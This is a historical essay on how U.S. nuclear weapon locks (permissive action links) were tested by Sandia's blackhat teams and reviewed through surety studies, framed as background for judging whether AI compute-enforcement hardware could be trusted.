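# How nuclear weapon locks were tested in secret, and whether AI enforcement hardware could be trusted the same way

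## What use control is and why it was tested in secret

In American nuclear weapons work, use control means the devices, systems and procedures that allow authorized use of a weapon in time while preventing or delaying an unauthorized detonation. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), which blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. Their detailed workings are secret, and so are the results of government engineers' attempts to defeat them.

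The weapons agencies group use control with safety and security under the name "surety". Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, distinguishes the three by the event each is meant to prevent. Safety concerns a nuclear detonation that starts spontaneously or by accident. Security concerns the loss of a weapon, or of secret information about it, to someone who could misuse it. Use control applies when security has failed and concerns whether an adversary who has the weapon can produce a nuclear detonation with it.

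This makes use control hard to quantify. Safety engineers work to published numerical limits. The U.S. Department of Energy's current order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), limits the chance of premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions and one in a million for each credible accident. For use control, the order's public text gives no number. It requires design features to allow timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation, and further requirements are in a classified attachment. According to Stevens, the risk is hard to quantify because it depends on the threat, and nobody can attach a meaningful probability to a threat scenario.

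### The conflict with readiness

A nuclear weapon also has to work when the president orders its use. In the 1940s, designers at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, aimed for no more than one dud in fifty thousand. According to Stevens, a joint civilian and military committee relaxed that goal to one in a hundred in the early 1950s and concluded that nobody could verify a weapon's reliability short of using it in war. A PAL adds ways for a weapon to fail, because it works as a switch in the arming circuits that stays open until it receives the code. If the PAL breaks or the code never arrives, the weapon is a dud.

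The U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) therefore requires protection against two opposite failures. The first is deliberate unauthorized use, which means an unauthorized nuclear detonation, or the theft of a nuclear explosive, through a deliberate malevolent act. The second is denial of authorized use, an unauthorized act that stops a weapon from working when the proper authority has ordered its use. Testing a lock only by trying to open it misses the second failure, because an adversary may be content to jam it.

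Use control can also conflict with safety. Safety devices, like PALs, are switches that stay open in the arming circuits. Safety engineers want theirs to close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably committed to the target, while a PAL should close soon after the order arrives so that the weapon is ready. Sandia, the engineering laboratory in Albuquerque that designs both, has kept them in separate hardware and under separate research organizations, but they still conflict in the field. Stevens describes a dispute over the B61-5 bomb, which aging F-4 aircraft carried on alert for NATO. One of the bomb's two detonation-safety features required a signal that the F-4 could not send in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it when entering the PAL code. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the feature at loading, and the bombs stood alert without it.

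### From guards to locks

The earliest American weapons needed no such lock because crews kept the fissile core in a capsule, apart from the rest of the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the capsules until the president released them to the military. In the mid-1950s the laboratories moved to a design that sealed the fissile material inside the high explosive, so a stored weapon contained everything it needed to detonate.

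In January 1958 an Air Force group studying the safety of a new missile warhead found that someone who knew the circuits and had some equipment and a little time could set off this warhead, or any other the group had examined. Guards were therefore the main barrier. Sandia's engineers responded with switches that close only when they sense the conditions of flight. They mainly wanted to prevent mistakes by friendly troops.

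A switch of that kind is no use in a demolition charge, which never flies. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented one that could close on a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses made up a code, Stevens writes, though not in the cryptographic sense. Two of Wilkes's colleagues described this work in 1960, in a routine briefing, to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. That December Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the weapons program. Its members came home highly critical of how the United States kept custody of weapons assigned to allied forces. Agnew made the connection: with a coded switch inside, a weapon could stand ready at an allied base while Americans held back the code. So the PAL began as a safety component that someone saw a second use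 for. (Stevens had no part in these events and relies on documents and on conversations with those who did. His is also a Sandia man's account of a Sandia success.)

By February 1961 the Joint Committee had given a study of the NATO arrangements to the new president, John F. Kennedy. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted shipments of nuclear weapons to the European allies until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records.

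The military was less sure that it needed a device. Three high-level committees studied the question between the spring of 1961 and the following winter: one under Marvin Stern of the Pentagon's research office, one under a retired general, Earle Partridge, and one at the Defense Atomic Support Agency. Some of the committees recommended no hardware because they considered security measures sufficient. Partridge's group found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but wanted steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to other countries' forces, according to a National Security Archive account in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained to Kennedy that the group had not concentrated on weapons security.

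Guards are a reasonable defense against an outside thief. The National Security Archive quotes two other fears from the period, an ally seizing a weapon and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Guards help less with these, because the ally's forces may outnumber them and the person trying to fire the weapon may be a guard. Sandia had called its device a "prescribed" action link, but the military services insisted on "permissive" and won.

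Kennedy settled the matter on June 6, 1962, with National Security Action Memorandum 160, which The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) preserves together with the advice behind it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

- stop a single psychotic individual;
- satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control;
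- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- keep a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already partly achieved the first. The last would require further development. He assessed the best available equipment instead of designing for any one of the four. He concluded that it had shortcomings but would give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops in a crisis. The government therefore ordered its first locks before deciding exactly whom they had to withstand, which makes it harder to judge whether they are good enough.

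Wiesner said the equipment was simple and would not make the weapons themselves less reliable, although they would not work if the code failed to arrive. Any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness, and the degree of control, that existed before the lock. A sound lock therefore guaranteed little unless someone also checked who had the code.

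Wiesner estimated the cost of five programs. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every weapon sent or due to go to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964. The National Security Council issued its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* in March 1963. Because the work was rushed, the batteries and chargers of the early equipment were unreliable. Stevens recalls that some officers believed civilians had forced them to use hardware bad enough to endanger their missions.

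### Two departments

Those civilians worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons duties passed to the Energy Department in the 1970s. Since 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside that department, has carried out those duties and overseen three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive itself, and Sandia designs most of what surrounds it, including the arming and firing systems and the use-control devices. Livermore had a more tamper-resistant PAL concept. After Kennedy's order, the commission made Sandia mainly responsible for advanced PALs, and Sandia adapted Livermore's work. The armed services, under the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in the Energy Department's current orders), hold the weapons, guard them and would use them.

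Sandia nearly lost its part in this work. By 1952 the commission and the Pentagon were quarreling over who should design which parts of the weapon, and one proposal would have limited the civilian side to the nuclear system and its firing components. Donald Quarles, then Sandia's president, argued successfully that the civilian side should keep responsibility for the weapon's whole electrical system. The PAL later became part of that system, so the organization that designs the lock is separate from the one the lock restrains.

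Congress had meant civilians to do more than design the weapons. At first the commission physically possessed the weapons' cores, and a general who wanted to use one needed a civilian to hand it over. That arrangement eroded during the 1950s as the military asked to disperse the weapons. According to a paper on custody that Belk sent to Bundy (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*), transfers authorized for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left less than 10 percent of the stockpile under the commission's control. Civilian control then depended on designing the weapons and having a say in whether they were fit to deploy. The U.S. Department of Energy calls this "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility" and says its purpose is to protect public health and safety. Stevens adds the practical reason that officers and political appointees move on after a few years, while laboratory engineers may spend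 a career on the same weapons.

The military and the commission shared responsibility but did not always share information. In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, began keeping some of them on alert with the capsules already loaded in the bombs' insertion mechanisms. Stevens writes that the commission learned of the change only when reliability problems appeared.

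### Which weapons had locks

Kennedy's order concerned weapons in Europe, and the pattern it set lasted. The U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety Annual Report to The President* (1989) lists the use-control design feature of each weapon in the stockpile in a table, where 11 of the 31 entries read "None".

| Use-control design feature, 1989 | Entries | Weapons |
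|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | B53-1, W56-4, B57-1, W62, W68, W69, W71, W76, W78, W87-0, W88 |
| Combination lock | 2 | W33, W48 |
| PAL, Category A | 1 | W50 |
| PAL, Category B | 3 | B43, B57-2, B61-0 |
| PAL, Category D | 10 | B28-0/1, B61-2, B61-5, B61-7, W70-1, W70-3, W79, W80-0, W80-1, B83 |
| PAL, Category F | 4 | B61-3, B61-4, W84, W85 |

Every warhead for an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile is in the first row, including the W88 for the Navy's Trident II, which had only just entered production. A warhead still in development for a small intercontinental missile was to have no such feature either. Location explains this better than age does. The departments told the president that all weapons on foreign soil had combination locks or PALs. Wiesner had offered combination locks in 1962 as a stopgap for certain bombs, and 27 years later they still secured two types of artillery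 shell.

The table lists types and versions of weapons, so 11 of 31 is not a share of the warheads in the stockpile. "None" does not mean that anyone who reached the weapon could use it, because the two departments count operating procedures and system safety rules as use control along with design features. Outsiders cannot judge how much protection those procedures provided. The departments had trouble comparing weapons too, and told the president almost three decades after the first PALs that use control still lacked standards, criteria and a generally accepted method of evaluation.

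### Why outsiders could not look

That admission reached the president in a classified document, which was later made public with passages and charts blacked out. The case for such secrecy is stronger for locks than for most government equipment. The 1958 study group had listed knowledge of the circuits first among the things an intruder would need. In a 1961 safety report he helped write for the weapons laboratories, Stevens singled out the detailed circuit descriptions in military manuals and training courses as a serious weakness in the protection against deliberate acts. A list of the ways a lock had failed in tests would help a thief even more. The Energy Department therefore keeps use-control designs and vulnerabilities in their own restricted categories, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, which are open only to people with a valid need to know, according to ComplianceOnline's summary of the rule,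 *DOE O 452.7 Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2010).

Secrecy also hindered engineers. Stevens thinks the long classification of the electrical detonators used in nuclear weapons kept specialists elsewhere from appreciating how such weapons could be made safe. Citizens and allied governments could not examine a PAL, hire an expert to attack one or read the results of tests in which Sandia's own "blackhat" teams played the adversary. They had to rely on the U.S. government's word that people with full access had tried hard to defeat the devices and had honestly reported what they found.

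AI enforcement hardware means proposed chips or attached devices that would report on, restrict or block the use of AI computing power according to set rules. These devices raise the same difficulty, because their makers may have good reasons to keep designs and known weaknesses secret, yet the public and rival governments would have to believe that the devices do what they are supposed to do and nothing else. The following sections are about whether the methods that satisfied American officials about nuclear locks could also satisfy people outside the government or in other countries.

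## How Sandia's blackhat teams attacked their own locks

Sandia called the designer of a protective device the "whitehat" and whoever tried to defeat it the "blackhat". Almost everything public about this work comes from a few pages of Stevens's history, which draws on "Blackhatting", a 53-page review he wrote in November 1981 as he prepared to take charge of the division that attacked PAL hardware. He took no part in the early attacks, so the account is a manager's reconstruction of events up to twenty years old. He relied on old Sandia telephone books to chart who had worked on what, and warned that the dates were approximate.

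### What counted as blackhatting

The formal name for these attacks was "adversary simulation". Stevens defines it as an organized attempt to overcome the features a designer has added to stop an adversary from tampering with an object in particular ways. The attempt could be an experiment, an analysis or both. To keep the assessment independent, someone other than the designer had to make it, though that person could be a close colleague.

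Testing can have two aims, called design analysis and effectiveness assessment. Design analysis looks for weaknesses in the hardware so that the designer can correct or avoid them. Effectiveness assessment determines how much protection the design gives. A successful attack is valuable for design analysis because it gives the designer something to fix. It is much less useful for effectiveness assessment, because one engineer's success by one route does not show how long the repaired lock would hold against a different or better-equipped engineer.

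To measure a lock's effectiveness, the tester has to describe the attacker. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a much later Sandia guide to this kind of testing, poses this as the question "Secure from whom?" Kennedy's science adviser had given four different answers in 1962. Stevens describes command disablement, a related family of devices, as ways to put part of a weapon out of action "for a time delay against a specific threat". This suggests that a lock's strength can likewise be measured by how long it would delay a particular attacker.

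Stevens also says that the blackhats attacked only the protective hardware, and did not examine the management of the codes or any other administrative procedure. That is a large omission, and Sandia knew how much depended on procedure. Two of its engineers, Donald Cotter and Leon Smith, had gone to Europe to help American officers devise a system for managing the codes and releasing them on the president's authority.

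In a December 1975 paper that Stevens reprints, he and Marvin Gustavson of Lawrence Livermore wrote that the chain of control was only as strong as its weakest link. They credited the armed services with major improvements to the links between the national authorities and the warhead. The blackhats' tests covered one link in that chain, so even a perfect result would have left the others untested.

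### The first lock

The first target was Donald Wilkes's coded switch, which came from a component-development division under Robert Stromberg. For the first attack, Sandia delivered prototype hardware to a Washington facility of the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the U.S. government. People there tried for about two weeks to recover the switch's code and failed.

John Kane, another engineer in Stromberg's division, was not satisfied with that. He ran a series of experiments that Stevens calls highly imaginative and worked out how to recover the code, which the government's professional codebreakers had been unable to do. His own division had invented the lock. Wilkes later became interested in countering more advanced protection systems and also switched sides, joining the blackhats.

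Stevens does not date either attempt or say how long Kane needed, what drawings and spare parts the agency's people had, or what Sandia did about the weakness. For an evaluator, Sandia's response is the most important omission because the program was moving very fast. Air Force units with custody of the first missiles to be fitted received conversion kits about seven months after the money became available. The public account does not establish whether the test worked as intended, with Kane getting in before production and the designers fixing the fault. If he got in later, locks with a known weakness may have been on duty in Europe.

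### Knowledge against independence

Kane and Wilkes worked in the same division, which made it hard for Stevens to keep claiming that adversary simulation must be independent to be effective and credible. The episode led him to think that deep immersion in the technology, in this case small electromechanical switches, might matter more.

Kane has a good argument about effectiveness. The PAL's code was not a cipher, so an attacker had to defeat a mechanism. Kane knew mechanisms of that kind and worked among the people who had built this one, whereas the National Security Agency's expertise was in codes.

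The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two attempts probably differed in length and motive, and perhaps in access, as well as in expertise. Kane also had the advantage of going second. A single case proves little, particularly one that people remembered because the attack worked. Historians don't hear about insiders who doubted their division's product but let the matter drop.

The episode supports Stevens much less on credibility than on effectiveness. When an attack succeeds, the attacker's loyalties hardly matter, because he produces the code and anyone with the switch can check it. If the attack fails, everybody else has to trust that he had what he needed, tried hard and reported everything. (How much even an honest failure proves is a separate, statistical question.) An engineer's report that he failed isn't very credible when his supervisor is also responsible for the lock.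 Kane succeeded, so nobody had to rely on his word, and his case cannot show that independence is unnecessary when an attack fails.

Independence also protects the person who brings unwelcome news. Stevens gives an example from 1967, though it concerns a safety review, not a lock. The government planned to set off a nuclear explosive underground in New Mexico to release natural gas, and each of the three weapons laboratories had a vote in the safety study. Bob Reed, Sandia's member, objected to Livermore's plan to disengage a mechanical safety feature before lowering the device down the hole. He prevailed, and the test had to wait while Livermore made changes. Livermore's test director attacked Reed personally and asked Jack Howard, a senior Sandia manager, to remove him from such studies, but Howard did not. If Reed had worked for Livermore, the request would have gone to managers who wanted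 the test to go ahead.

Stevens had a stake in this question. In 1994 a working group led from the Energy Department circulated a draft report that favored probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the chance of an accident from the probabilities of the events leading to it. He objected, among other things, that assessments would come to aim at "defensibility" in peer reviews, partly displacing Sandia's practice of relying on technical staff "deeply immersed in the relevant technologies". He called those staff assessments independent too, but put the word in quotation marks. By then he had spent most of his career running or advising such staff, so he was drawing on experience but also defending his own organization.

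### Separate attackers and outside contractors

Sandia's engineers soon disagreed about what should follow Wilkes's switch. One camp wanted another electromechanical device, the other wanted an electronic one, and they competed keenly. Kane remained the blackhat for the electromechanical switches, and managers appointed Chuck Gross, an electronics specialist who supervised his own division, as the blackhat for the electronic ones.

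Sandia assigned each attacker a design that used technology he knew. If it had asked each camp to attack the other's design, the attackers would have had plenty of motive but less knowledge. Gross was slightly less connected to the design he attacked than Kane had been to Wilkes's, but his division still belonged to the same department as the division that designed the components. That department, which developed radars, had introduced blackhatting to Sandia as a form of "loyal opposition", in which attackers were expected to attack in earnest while remaining part of the organization.

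The work then moved to a division under Del Olson that had dealt with the safety of complete weapon systems. Once the government had committed to putting PALs in weapons, Olson added a section for them under Max Newsom. When development of a more advanced protection system passed from Livermore to Sandia in 1963, Olson made use control the whole division's job. Newsom's section designed the components of the protection system. A second section, under Gene Ives, handled complete PAL and protection systems.

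Ives assigned two of his staff, Don Bickelman and Glenn Norris, to arrange attacks on the two main candidate technologies. This time Sandia hired outside contractors: the Stanford Research Institute, a large contract-research organization in California, and Braddock, Dunn and McDonald, a young firm near Albuquerque. The contracts ran for more than two years, from July 1963 to November 1965, compared with the National Security Agency's two weeks.

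Stevens says Sandia paid for outsiders because its own staff had become extremely specialized in nuclear weapons, which had its pitfalls. It did so even though it had seen an insider, Kane, beat an outside agency. Immersion in the technology had helped Kane see what the agency missed, but people who work on one technology for years may also share assumptions that nobody inside is well placed to notice.

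The contracts did less to fix the other weakness of an in-house test, its shared chain of command. Ives's section hired the attackers, Newsom's section designed the components, and both men reported to Olson. A young local firm also has an interest in pleasing the large laboratory that hires it. The history contains no sign that Braddock, Dunn and McDonald softened a finding, but a skeptic could not check this, because Stevens does not report what either contractor found.

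| Attacker | Position relative to the designers | Target | Result made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency facility | Separate agency | Prototype of the first PAL switch | Failed after about two weeks |
| John Kane | Inventor's own division | First PAL switch | Recovered the code |
| John Kane | Inside Sandia | Electromechanical designs for the next switch | None |
| Chuck Gross | Another division of the designers' department | Electronic designs for the next switch | None |
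| Stanford Research Institute; Braddock, Dunn and McDonald | Outside firms hired through the designers' division | The two main candidate technologies | None |
| Gustavus Simmons's division | Inside Sandia | Advanced protection system | None |

### A lock without a specification

The last attacker in the table arose from a problem that was new to Sandia's engineers, who were used to working to a specification. For a motion-sensing safety switch of the same period, for example, the manufacturer had to hold the diameter of a small piston to within 20 millionths of an inch. That was very hard, but an inspector could measure the piston and say whether it passed.

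Use control had no such figure. When it became one of Sandia's main development programs in mid-1963, according to Stevens, nobody had defined the threats or the proper responses to them, and the designers had no performance specification to work to or test against. Sandia therefore set up a "Counter-Effort" division to study the problem from the attacker's side. Kane and an electronics specialist joined it temporarily as tutors. Under Gustavus Simmons, blackhatting the advanced protection system became a permanent practice and no longer depended on one engineer's dissatisfaction.

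Using tutors was a sensible answer to the dispute about knowledge and independence. A separate division had no design of its own to defend, and the people who knew the switches best could teach it where to look. But the division was still part of Sandia, so its separation from the designers would have reassured Sandia's managers more than it would have reassured a foreign government.

Money and people were unusually plentiful at the time. The end of atmospheric nuclear testing in 1963 freed technical staff, and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara's cancellations and delays freed weapons engineers. Advanced development grew from perhaps 10 to 15 percent of Sandia's research and development to more than 40 percent. Stevens calls the period unusual, so the early blackhats may have had more resources than such a program would get in ordinary years.

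Kennedy's 1962 order also led to the protection system that Simmons's division attacked. In it, he told the laboratories to develop ways for a weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The commission received an extra $23 million for this work and for the PALs in Europe. Sandia called the result a permissive arming and protection system. It was meant for the hardest case on the science adviser's list, a weapon in the hands of an organized group or a foreign power.

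An adversary could deny authorized use by triggering such a system to destroy a weapon its owners still needed. Stevens does not say whether the blackhats tested for that.

Stevens ran into a related difficulty in 1969, after moving to weapon safety. He was considering a mechanism that would set off a weapon's conventional explosive in a severe accident or an attempted bypass. This would prevent a nuclear detonation but scatter plutonium. He asked a small task group how great a risk of scattered plutonium the public might accept. The group concluded that any numerical goal would have to be so strict that weapon designers could not tolerate the constraints. It had the most trouble with deliberate acts, and Stevens ended the work.

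### The system nobody ordered

By the middle of 1965 Sandia had finished its advanced use-control projects for nuclear weapons. It shelved the technology until it could find a customer, and the team of designers, the whitehats, broke up. Simmons and his division turned to uses outside weapons, and he later worked on equipment for verifying arms-control treaties. The outside contracts ran until November, so some of the hired blackhats may have still been working after the whitehats broke up.

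Stevens does not say that the attacks went badly, and other parts of his history suggest different reasons why the system found no customer. There were few new weapons to put such a system in. He describes almost no creative weapon projects between 1962 and the missile-defense warheads of the late 1960s. Stevens and Gustavson explained in a 1975 paper that engineers could sometimes add the latest control technology to an existing weapon, but most major advances had to wait for a new warhead.

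The armed services were also unenthusiastic, and although the blackhats could tell Sandia how good a lock was, they had no way to get the military to order a better one. In 1968, when a joint committee on safeguards toured NATO's nuclear sites, Gustavson was one of its technical observers but could not get clearance for the trip. People openly said this was because he kept advocating advanced use control. On the same tour, Stevens heard an Air Force officer speak with hostility about the civilian official in charge because of PALs.

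### What the later record shows

Blackhatting continued after 1965. Stevens's chart covers Sandia's specialists in adversary simulation and use control up to 1981, and marks code-named experiments that involved people from several organizations. Some of the specialists moved to other jobs, including Norris, who had helped arrange the outside attacks. He joined the new weapon-safety department at the end of the 1960s and applied his experience as an attacker to work on accidents.

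The list of Stevens's working papers at the back of the history includes one from December 1976 on what an insider could do if he was allowed near a weapon to perform an authorized task. It paid particular attention to the two-man rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon. Stevens says the paper was a factor in a decision to put protective covers over weapon hardware at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. This is a rare public case of an analysis of deliberate misuse leading to a visible change. The paper examined a combination of people, rules and hardware, which the blackhats' usual assignment excluded.

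In 1977 he added what he called the third-party problem, in which a skilled person might tamper with equipment in advance and be somewhere else when the tampering took effect. Guards and two-man rules are a poor defense against that because they rely on watching the people who are present. A memo that December proposed ways to measure the performance of devices that disable or destroy a weapon, so Sandia was still looking for the standard it had lacked in 1963. There was still no generally accepted one in 1989.

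The last entries date from the early 1980s. One describes a memo on how to keep adversaries from reverse-engineering use-control hardware, which enclosed a colleague's proposal for improving "active protection systems". People were evidently still considering weapons that react to an attack, an idea shelved in 1965, but the entry does not record whether anyone adopted the proposal.

Sandia's later public statements are general. Its 1999 brochure, *What is Surety*, credits the laboratory with a culture of "continual, independent assessment", but names no blackhat team and gives no result of an attack on a lock. The brochure instead cites the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation, which is good evidence about safety but does not show whether a PAL would withstand a deliberate attempt to defeat it.

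The brochure also traces Sandia's work on information security back to use control, and the laboratory has been more open about that field. Sandia National Laboratories' *Keep telling yourself* describes a red team, now the usual name for blackhats, that Michael Skroch started in 1996 to attack computer systems. Its clients included two very large corporations and several government agencies. Ruth Duggan, who led the team, said it had found specific weaknesses in every system. Those were commercial and government networks, so the result can't be applied to PALs. But it shows that a competent red team expects to find something, and that a long run of clean reports from one would need explaining.

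The newer team has about 20 core members who attack systems regularly and can call on more than 120 specialists elsewhere in Sandia, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Like Simmons's division with its tutors, it is a standing group of attackers who borrow expertise as they need it, but on a larger scale. It also examines security policies and procedures along with the equipment, at every stage from concept to operation, whereas the nuclear blackhats, as Stevens defined them, examined only the hardware.

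A red team's value depends on more than how it is organized. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* lists the biggest obstacles to a successful assessment, which concern why the client needs it, what the team must deliver, who performs it and how the client will use the results. The guide also describes red teaming as something that should become a science-based engineering tool. In *Extended defense systems*, a 2006 Sandia report, Merkle makes a similar case to the nuclear security agency. He proposes a formal language, based on set theory, for describing attackers and defenders, so that neither the numbers nor the verbal judgments in an assessment get too much weight. Four decades after the Counter-Effort division began work without a specification, Sandia's analysts were still trying to find a rigorous way to describe an adversary.

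The public record on nuclear locks themselves contains one failed attack and one successful one, both on the first PAL switch. It omits the contractors' findings, the results of the code-named experiments and any account of how PALs now in service have performed against blackhats. Stevens wrote his history for readers inside Sandia, and its title page carries a warning that people involved in the events might not agree with it. The public version is pared down, and he recommends the classified one to readers with the right clearance because it has more detail and gives the outcomes of "certain contentious but classified events".

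## How weapon systems are reviewed and approved from design to dismantlement

Sandia's blackhats attacked individual devices, but the officials who approve a nuclear weapon for service have to judge a whole system: the warhead, the missile or aircraft that carries it, the crews, the storage sites and the procedures. They rely on a series of reviews that starts while engineers are comparing concepts and ends when plant workers take the weapon apart.

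The Department of Defense (1996) published the most detailed public account of the military's reviews in a manual it has since replaced. In the current manual, the Department of Defense (2014) still requires formal studies throughout a system's life, against four standards now called surety standards. A change in May 2021 revised how officials coordinate safety rules and how long they have to do so. The Department of Defense (2024) has reissued the policy directive behind the manual as an instruction. The outline of the 1996 procedure still holds, but some of its deadlines and agency names are out of date.

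On the civilian side, the Energy Department issued two orders on August 5, 2026. Order 452.1G sets the surety standards, and Order 452.4E covers security and use control.

| Check | Who takes part | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation during design | Energy Department program office and laboratories; a Defense Department review panel | Design documents, tests, military requirements | Whether the design meets its requirements |
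| Safety study | Voting members from the services, Strategic Command, a defense agency and the Energy Department | Technical descriptions, past findings, launch studies, visits to units | Whether the system meets the four standards; draft safety rules |
| Safety rules | The service, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Energy Department | The study group's report and the service's proposal | Approval by the Secretary of Defense |
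| Unit inspection | Service inspectors; a defense agency for some units | Records, facilities, and work done mostly on training weapons | Whether the unit is fit to handle nuclear weapons |
| Stockpile surveillance | Energy Department, laboratories and plants | Examination and tests of stockpile weapons and parts | Whether parts still meet requirements and remain unaltered |
| Dismantlement | Energy Department study group and field manager | Processes, tools, testers and facilities | Whether the work may go ahead |

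### Evaluation during design

Under the 1996 scheme, a weapon passed through seven phases from concept study to retirement. A joint group from the two departments first asked whether the idea was feasible. A project officers group, led by an officer from the service that would use the weapon, then took over and met for the rest of the weapon's life. Its members weighed safety, security and use control against cost, performance and reliability.

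The designers' requirements came from two documents. The "military characteristics" specified how the weapon had to perform, and the "stockpile-to-target sequence" described the normal and abnormal conditions it might meet between storage and use. Full-scale engineering could begin only after the Secretaries of Defense and Energy had both agreed.

The Defense Department, in effect the customer, had its own panel, the Design Review and Acceptance Group, to check the Energy Department's design against these documents. The panel reported through the service to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. The delivery system has separate criteria. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2020) applies to every organization involved in such a system, from its designers to the units that operate it.

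The U.S. Department of Energy's Order 452.1G requires the laboratories to document how they have considered surety from the conceptual phase onward. The Office of Defense Programs, which runs the weapons program, evaluates safety, security and use control at the design reviews and when it narrows down the competing designs. The order's classified attachment contains specific delay times for use-control equipment. Some are thresholds that a design has to meet, and others are objectives that evaluators have to consider. Today's evaluators therefore have figures to test against, which Sandia's engineers lacked in 1963. Outsiders cannot learn how long the delay times are or what kind of attacker they are based on.

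The public standards are stricter about accidents than about malevolent acts. For work on nuclear explosives, the department requires two independent positive measures (design features, procedures or other controls) against each credible accident that could lead to a detonation, so that the second can interrupt the accident if the first fails. It also requires positive measures against malevolent acts but does not specify a second, independent layer.

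The same difference appears in the design standards. New and refurbished weapons "must" have features to prevent a detonation in an accident or after an unauthorized act. They "should" have features to prevent deliberate unauthorized use, in line with the classified attachment. The attachment may make the second standard as binding as the first, so the public wording does not prove that use control is weaker. But members of the public can hold the department to much less on use control.

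### The safety study groups

A service convened a safety study group for a single study and disbanded the group after accepting its report. The members were officers and civilians from the services, Strategic Command, the Energy Department and the Defense Special Weapons Agency, the successor to the Defense Nuclear Agency. The chair was normally a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of similar rank. According to *Nuclear Weapons Surety*, the 1989 report to the president by the Departments of Defense and Energy, the Energy Department had a vote in every service's studies of its nuclear weapon systems.

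The Department of Defense barred anyone directly responsible for designing, developing or producing a system from being a member of the group that studied it. They could still attend as advisers and contribute to the discussion through the member they represented, but they had no formal voice and could not submit findings. This let the study group use the designers' knowledge without giving them a say in its conclusions, and it was a practical answer to the problem that John Kane's success had raised at Sandia.

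The rule made individuals independent, but it did much less to make their organizations independent. The service that convened the group also wanted the weapon, and the Energy Department, which supplied a member, had designed the warhead. The arrangement depended on the two departments having conflicting interests. They often did, but both would have preferred, for example, not to withdraw a weapon that had no replacement.

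Thirty days before a study, the service sent each member organization a description of the system and how crews would use it, an account of its safety features, and the current or draft rules. The Energy Department supplied the warhead's history and explained how its safety and use-control features helped meet the standards. It also had to list the conditions in which the warhead's design alone did not meet the military requirements. The members could read earlier findings, accident and inspection reports, and units' complaints about faulty equipment.

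The study group then watched crews operate the system at a representative sample of sites, with training or inert weapons where possible, and reviewed how a delivery unit checked that an order to use a weapon was genuine. Unlike Sandia's blackhats, the group examined procedures, but watching a crew follow a procedure correctly is a much weaker test than trying to deceive the crew.

The group measured what it saw against four standards. They required positive measures:

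- to keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield;
- to prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders;
- to prevent the same things from happening inadvertently;
- to keep weapons adequately secure.

The standard on deliberate acts covered use control. The manual defined "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, so a system could meet the standard and still have a known way to fail.

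An initial study came before full-scale engineering, when changes were still cheap. A pre-operational study had to finish early enough for safety rules to be in force 60 days before the first weapons arrived or the system became operational. The group then reviewed the system in the second year after the rules were approved and at least every five years after that. An accident, a modification or a change in how crews used the weapon could lead to a special study. The service could order one, but the Energy Department had to request it through the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear matters.

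A study group could find that a system met the standards, that it did not, or that the group could not verify that it did. The third verdict kept a lack of evidence from counting as a pass, which mattered because the Energy Department had withdrawn its assurance about certain older weapons in 1989. A failing verdict did not automatically take a weapon out of service. The group could draft rules that let operations continue "with an identified vulnerability" while making them as safe as the mission allowed. If a majority found hazardous conditions, the chair could recommend immediate limits or a halt, and had to notify the service by the fastest means available.

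Every member signed the report, with any minority opinions attached, and after that only administrative errors could be corrected. The service whose weapon was reviewed then had to approve or disapprove each recommendation in writing, give its reasons, and name a corrective action for each one it accepted. The member organizations received copies of both the group's report and the service's response. Every July the service reported to the Pentagon on the corrective actions still open.

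### Unauthorized-launch studies

Part of the study group's evidence came from analyses of how someone might launch or release a weapon without authority. The U.S. Air Force has a standing organization for this work. The Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch and Launch Action Studies* (1993) replaced a January 1987 regulation. In April 2023, the service certified the latest public version, *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019), as current.

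In an unauthorized-launch study, analysts look for weaknesses that one or more people could exploit to get past a system's safety and security features. They must consider open and secret attempts, by people with and without authorized access. They study the missile or aircraft as well as the weapon, and they follow equipment through its whole life, including when it is away from an operational base. This is much broader than the blackhats' assignment. The work also differs from theirs because the instruction requires an analysis and a report, and its public text does not require anyone to attack real equipment.

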